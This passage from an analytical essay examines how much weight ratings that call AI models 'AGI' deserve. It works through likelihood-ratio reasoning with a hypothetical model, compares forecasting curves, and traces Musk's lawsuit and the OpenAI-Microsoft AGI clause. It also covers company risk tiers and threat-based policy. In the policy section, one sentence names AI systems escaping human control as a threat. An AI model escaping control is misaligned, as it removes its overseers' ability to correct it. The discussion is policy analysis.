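OpenAI may not have been free to declare AGI sooner, though. *Pathways to AGI* describes leaked documents in which the two companies required $100 billion in profits before anyone could declare it. Hendrycks and colleagues object to defining AGI by profit, because a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. The profit condition is the clearest case of commercial interests shaping a definition, but no published rating of GPT-4, GPT-5 or Astra seems to have used it.

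Commercial interests are more visible in what companies choose to publish. OpenAI left GDPval out of Astra's results, and Altman gave thin evidence for putting o1 at stage two. Both made the models look stronger than a fuller account might have, though neither proves bad faith.

Critics and independent testers have interests too. ARC Prize designs the tests it uses to judge models, and people who have spent years arguing that AGI is far away have reputations to protect. Aguilera Briones records these professional and intellectual commitments separately from financial ones because they carry different weight as evidence. He also warns against treating a disagreement about theory as a conflict of interest, and admits that he would benefit professionally if others adopted his framework.

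A rater's motives matter less when others can apply the same rule to the same evidence. ARC Prize ran its own test on o3, and anyone can grade a model on the battery and dispute the published total. OpenAI's stages are defined so loosely that the company can settle doubtful cases in its own favour without breaking any published rule, so its interests probably affect the stages more than they affect the 57% or the ARC-AGI scores.

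## How much a single placement should count in forecasts and policy

Most people see a placement as a headline, such as "GPT-6 Astra is AGI". How far it should change their minds depends on how likely the rater was to give the same rating if the claim readers care about were false.

### The weight of a rating

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, can settle routine claims without supervision. After trying similar models, the insurer puts the chance at 20%. A testing firm then rates Heron as AGI. The weight of that evidence is its likelihood ratio:

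Likelihood ratio = P(rating, if Heron can do the work) / P(rating, if it can't)

To update its estimate, the insurer converts 20% into odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and multiplies by the ratio. Suppose the firm's scheme is lenient and gives the AGI label to 90% of models that can do the work and 60% of models that can't. The ratio is 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.375 and the chance to 27%. A strict scheme might give the label to 50% of the capable models and 5% of the others. Its ratio is 10, which raises the odds to 2.5 and the chance to 71%.

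| Scheme | Likelihood ratio of the label | Chance if Heron gets the label | Chance if the firm refuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| Strict | 10 | 71% | 12% |

The strict scheme misses half of the capable models, but its label is much better evidence of capability than the lenient scheme's because it rarely goes to models that aren't capable. A missing label is more informative under the lenient scheme. Nearly every capable model gets that scheme's label, so a model that fails to get it probably isn't capable.

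Whether the rating should change a decision also depends on what is at stake. Suppose that removing human checks would save the insurer $200,000 a year if Heron can do the work, and cost it $300,000 in mistakes if Heron can't. Removing them pays only if the chance that Heron can do the work is above 60%. The strict label would justify removing the checks. The lenient label makes it more likely that Heron can do the work, but not likely enough, so the insurer should keep them.

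The ratio depends on both the scheme and the claim being tested. A label that is strong evidence about how Heron handles insurance claims may be almost no evidence about whether it can run a laboratory. A score is also not a probability. GPT-5's 57% on the cognitive battery does not mean that it has a 57% chance of being AGI or that it can do 57% of jobs.

To estimate the ratio, the insurer needs a track record. If 10 of the 20 models it found capable had the strict label, and so did 2 of the 40 it found incapable, the rates are 50% and 5%. It can count these cases because it can check how well a model handles insurance claims without using the label. Nobody can count cases this way for the statement "this model is AGI", because there is no agreed list of AGI models. A placement is therefore more useful as evidence about a narrower statement that someone can check.

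A rater's usual opinions matter too. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already declared AGI once before GPT-6 Astra came out. He would probably have said the same about a wide range of models, so his statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If Gary Marcus accepted such a claim, that would be much stronger evidence because he usually rejects them. His rejections are weaker evidence for the same reason. This holds even if both men are sincere.

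### When a second rating adds little

If a second strict firm also rates Heron as AGI, the insurer might multiply the odds by 10 again and reach 96%. That is correct only if the two firms' errors are independent. If both firms use the same public benchmarks, and Heron saw many of the questions in training, whatever misled the first firm would probably mislead the second.

Suppose that once the first firm has given the label, the second gives it too 95% of the time if Heron can do the work and 90% of the time if it can't. The second label's likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so the insurer's estimate rises only from 71% to 73%.

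Feng, Jin and colleagues cited the Sparks paper on GPT-4 to support their "Embryonic" rating, and Elon Musk's lawyers cited it in a lawsuit. Someone who counted the paper, the rating and the lawsuit as three findings would be counting the same experiments up to three times.

Conflicting ratings can also be combined if they are independent. If Heron gets the lenient label but the strict firm refuses to give it one, the ratios are 1.5 and about 0.53. Although the verdicts seem to contradict each other, together they lower the insurer's estimate only slightly, from 20% to about 16%.

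### Two dates from the same two models

The choice of score matters even more in a forecast. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months apart. The cognitive battery gives them 27% and 57%, while Fourati's stricter average of the same results gives them 7% and 24%. A straight line through two scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂, reaches 100% after a further

29 × (100 − *s*₂) / (*s*₂ − *s*₁) months

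This is about 42 months for the battery's totals, which gives early 2029, and about 130 months for Fourati's scores, which gives mid-2036. The models and test results are the same, so the seven-year difference comes entirely from the method of averaging.

Neither date is a sound forecast. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that progress is steady. Other curves pass through the same points and give very different dates.

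| Curve | Battery total | Fourati's score |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line to 100% | Early 2029 | Mid-2036 |
| Constant percentage growth to 100% | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| S-shaped (logistic) curve to 95% | August 2030 | Mid-2032 |

The S-shaped curve flattens as it approaches the maximum and never quite reaches 100%, so the table gives the date for 95%.

The ten areas of the battery also improved at very different rates. GPT-5 was 43 points short of full marks, and 23 of those points were in storing memories, recalling facts and speed, where it scored the same as GPT-4. If a forecaster extended a separate trend line for each area, those three would never reach full marks. Developers can add images and sound to a text-only system only once, so the 10 points that GPT-5 gained that way won't recur.

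A single new feature could move either date a long way. If GPT-5 had earned 3 of the 10 points for storing memories, it would have scored about 55% on Fourati's stricter measure. His line would then reach 100% in late 2027, before the line for the ordinary total, which would reach it in mid-2028.

Published forecasts also depend heavily on what the forecaster is predicting. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys that give even odds by 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but only by 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates look late after the progress of the past two years, but the gap between them is still informative. Companies take time to adopt new machines, but they would be unlikely to take 69 years if the machines were better and cheaper, so the wording of the questions probably explains some of the gap.

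Huxiu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects "powerful AI" by the end of 2026 or early 2027. He avoids the term AGI and describes his target as a country of geniuses in a data centre. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose definition of AGI requires cheap robots and deployment at scale, put the chance of reaching it by 2043 at 0.4%. These forecasters disagree about the pace of progress, but they are also predicting different events, so averaging their forecasts would not produce a forecast of any particular event.

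A forecast is easier to check if it is about one version of one scheme. For example, people can check a forecast that a model will score at least 5 out of 10 for storing memories, under the October 2025 instructions, by the end of 2027, but they could still be disputing a forecast of "AGI by 2029" long after 2029.

### Musk's request that a court declare GPT-4 to be AGI

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left it, tried to give the AGI label legal force in his *Complaint* (2024), filed in a San Francisco court on 29 February. He asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI. If it was, Microsoft had no right to it, because Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology. Musk asked for the same ruling on Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project known from press reports.

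Musk's evidence was GPT-4's exam results and the Sparks paper. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th on a graduate admissions test of verbal skill, and 77% on an advanced sommelier exam. The Sparks paper said GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Musk's lawyers quoted the words "yet still incomplete" but argued that OpenAI had reached the threshold for AGI.

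Musk's complaint also switched between definitions. He first described AGI as a machine with human-like intelligence across a wide variety of tasks, a description GPT-4 arguably met. He then argued that GPT-4 was superior to people on "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at *most* such work. A model could pass every exam on Musk's list and still not meet the charter's definition, especially one that in 2023 mostly answered messages in a chat window.

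The complaint also acknowledged that the licence left the board of OpenAI's non-profit to decide whether the company had reached AGI, but Musk argued that the board was no longer independent. It had dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after which most of its members left. Musk alleged that Altman and Microsoft had chosen the replacements, who lacked expertise in AI and had every reason to delay. He argued that they would keep postponing a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI.

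OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in its reply, according to Fortune (2024). Musk withdrew it in June (Bloomberg Law, *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, 2024) but kept the right to sue again.

In the federal *Complaint*, filed that August, Musk asked the judge to declare Microsoft's licence void. If the licence was valid, he wanted a ruling that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and OpenAI's other next-generation language models were AGI and therefore outside it. The defendants denied that the models were AGI.

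The case went to trial without the request about AGI. MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) lists the four claims that the judge allowed to proceed in January 2026: unjust enrichment, constructive fraud, fraud and breach of charitable trust. Fortune (2026) reports that in May, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and did not rule on the merits. The jury was advisory, but the broadcaster DW reports that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

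Musk lost his lawsuit because he sued too late, and no court appears to have decided whether GPT-4 was AGI. The lawsuit should not change anyone's estimate either way, because his filing was an interested party's argument from evidence that was already public.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The licence in Musk's lawsuit was part of a partnership that began in 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the partnership's public wording. In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, and that definition is too loose to settle a commercial dispute.

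In private, the companies had a more concrete test based on $100 billion in profit. According to a December 2024 report by The Information that Willison quotes, OpenAI's systems needed only the *ability* to generate that much, which was the maximum due to its earliest investors. The test is still open to dispute because someone would have to judge whether a system could earn that much before it had done so.

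Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025), while Musk had worried that it never would. Both fears were reasonable because an interested party made the decision.

In October 2025, the companies added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms.

| Subject | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
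|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | Licence no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, whatever progress OpenAI makes |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
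| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology to build AGI | Limits on computing power until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

Under the 2025 terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights, so OpenAI stood to gain from one at Microsoft's expense. An outside panel would have made a declaration better evidence, because it could have rejected a premature one. But OpenAI's statement did not name the experts or give the definition they would apply. One panel using the charter and another using the $100 billion test could have reached opposite verdicts on the same model.

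Some reports say that the 2026 terms replaced the AGI clause with fixed dates. The company's statement confirms this for the payments, but the 2032 date for the licence was already in the 2025 terms. In April, the licence stopped being exclusive. The statement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison concludes that the clause is dead, and Greg Brockman's remark in September that AGI was no longer a trigger in the contract supports this. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, noting that the public documents do not explain why the companies changed the terms or whether the panel still has a role.

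The companies' terms are now much easier to apply because anyone can tell when 2030 ends. The drawback is that the date is fixed, so OpenAI will owe the same share of its revenue, up to the cap, whether its models stall or transform the economy.

### Risk tiers as grounds for action

Unlike the AGI clause, risk tiers tie safeguards to a specific danger. Anthropic's 2023 policy put that year's leading models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the tier for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine could. More recently, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity.

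A reader can act on a rating of "Critical for cybersecurity" without deciding whether Astra is AGI. A hospital that runs old software, for example, has good reason to update it sooner. The rating doesn't measure whether Astra can replace the hospital's accountants, so nobody should use it to judge that.

The consequences of error also differ. The insurer loses money if it trusts Heron too soon, so it needs a label that rarely goes to an incapable model. With a dangerous ability, missing a real case is usually worse than raising a false alarm. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss if Heron is dangerous, it is worth buying when the probability of danger is above 2%. A safety team with a prior of 20% should adopt it before seeing any rating, and should drop it only after very strong evidence that Heron is safe. A test that almost never rates a dangerous model as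 safe is therefore more useful to the team than one that rarely raises a false alarm.

Risk tiers share a weakness with the old AGI clause in that the companies write and apply them. Aguilera Briones compares how much each arrangement involves outsiders. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision after advice from an internal safety group, and the company publishes its reasons for changing the rules. Anthropic also makes its own decisions, but it publishes risk reports and a log of changes, and says it wants independent outside review. The 2025 panel went further than either by giving outsiders the power to verify a verdict, but it was part of a private contract that the public could not read in full or appeal against.

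A company that rates its own model as dangerous is more believable than one that rates its model as safe, since a dangerous rating usually brings extra costs and restrictions. But a dangerous rating can also be good publicity for the model's abilities, so the difference in credibility is smaller than it looks.

### Specific abilities or a general label

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) organise AI policy around particular threats: states racing for military dominance, terrorists using AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids, and AI systems escaping human control. (Hendrycks also led the team behind the cognitive battery.) To keep dangerous abilities from terrorists, they propose tracking advanced chips, protecting models' weights from theft, and having AI companies screen for misuse, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens.

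A government can do all of this without deciding whether any model is AGI. That is a strong reason to base policy on specific abilities, because models are much better at some tasks than others. A model could help someone make a virus while still scoring zero for storing memories, and a government that waited for it to pass the test battery would act too late. Restricting every model labeled AGI would also burden many that posed no such danger.

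Yet *Superintelligence Strategy* also contains the best argument for keeping a general label. The superintelligence in its title is AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is a general threshold. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that such an AI would be more than a new weapon, because it would speed up every later military invention, and that nobody can foresee some of the weapons that might follow. A list of specific dangers would leave those weapons out.

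Scores on different tests tend to rise together, so a large rise in a model's overall score is a reason to expect gains in abilities that nobody has tested yet. Some policies also depend on general ability. A ministry planning for unemployment or changes to schools needs to know how much of people's work AI can do, and a cybersecurity tier would help little with that.

Aguilera Briones grants that a common threshold also lets countries compare results and recognise each other's audits, and saves small states the cost of writing their own standards. He worries that many governments will adopt definitions written by foreign companies and then have to accept every revision. His example is Latin America, where 19 countries produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of global AI investment. He suggests that such countries use shared definitions but train enough experts to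 dispute them and refuse changes.

Revisions to an index are a problem for any law that cites its scores. Suppose a government had decided in August 2025 to regulate every model that scored above 60 on Artificial Analysis' index. The law would have covered GPT-5 at first, but not after revisions to the index cut the model's score to 35. To avoid this, the law would have needed to name a version of the index.

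The general label therefore seems most useful for deciding when to investigate. If Heron's successor makes a large jump on a broad battery of tests, a regulator has a good reason to test its abilities in hacking, biology and unsupervised work. The results of those specific tests should determine the safeguards.

### What to ask before relying on a placement

Anyone who plans to act on a placement should first find out the following.

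- **The claim that matters to the decision.** "Can it settle our insurance claims?" is easier to check than "Is it AGI?", and the same label may be strong evidence for one and nearly worthless for the other.
- **The exact system.** This includes the model's version, its harness, its tools and its effort setting.
- **The version of the scheme and the date of the judgement.** A recent document may repeat an old rating.
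- **The tasks, the comparison group and the rule for combining results.** A change to any of them can reverse the verdict.
- **The required success rate.** A model that succeeds half the time may be useful to a programmer who checks its work and dangerous for an unsupervised payments system.
- **Whether anyone tested the system.** The rating may be only an estimate, or a reading of the maker's own documents.
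- **Who made the judgement and what they stood to gain.** It helps to know whether the same rater has ever given an unwelcome verdict.
- **Which evidence it shares with other ratings.** Five articles about one launch table amount to one piece of evidence.
- **How often systems that lack the ability in question get the same rating.** This is half of the likelihood ratio, and raters hardly ever publish it. A buyer can make a rough estimate by trying several models with the same rating on a sample of the real work.
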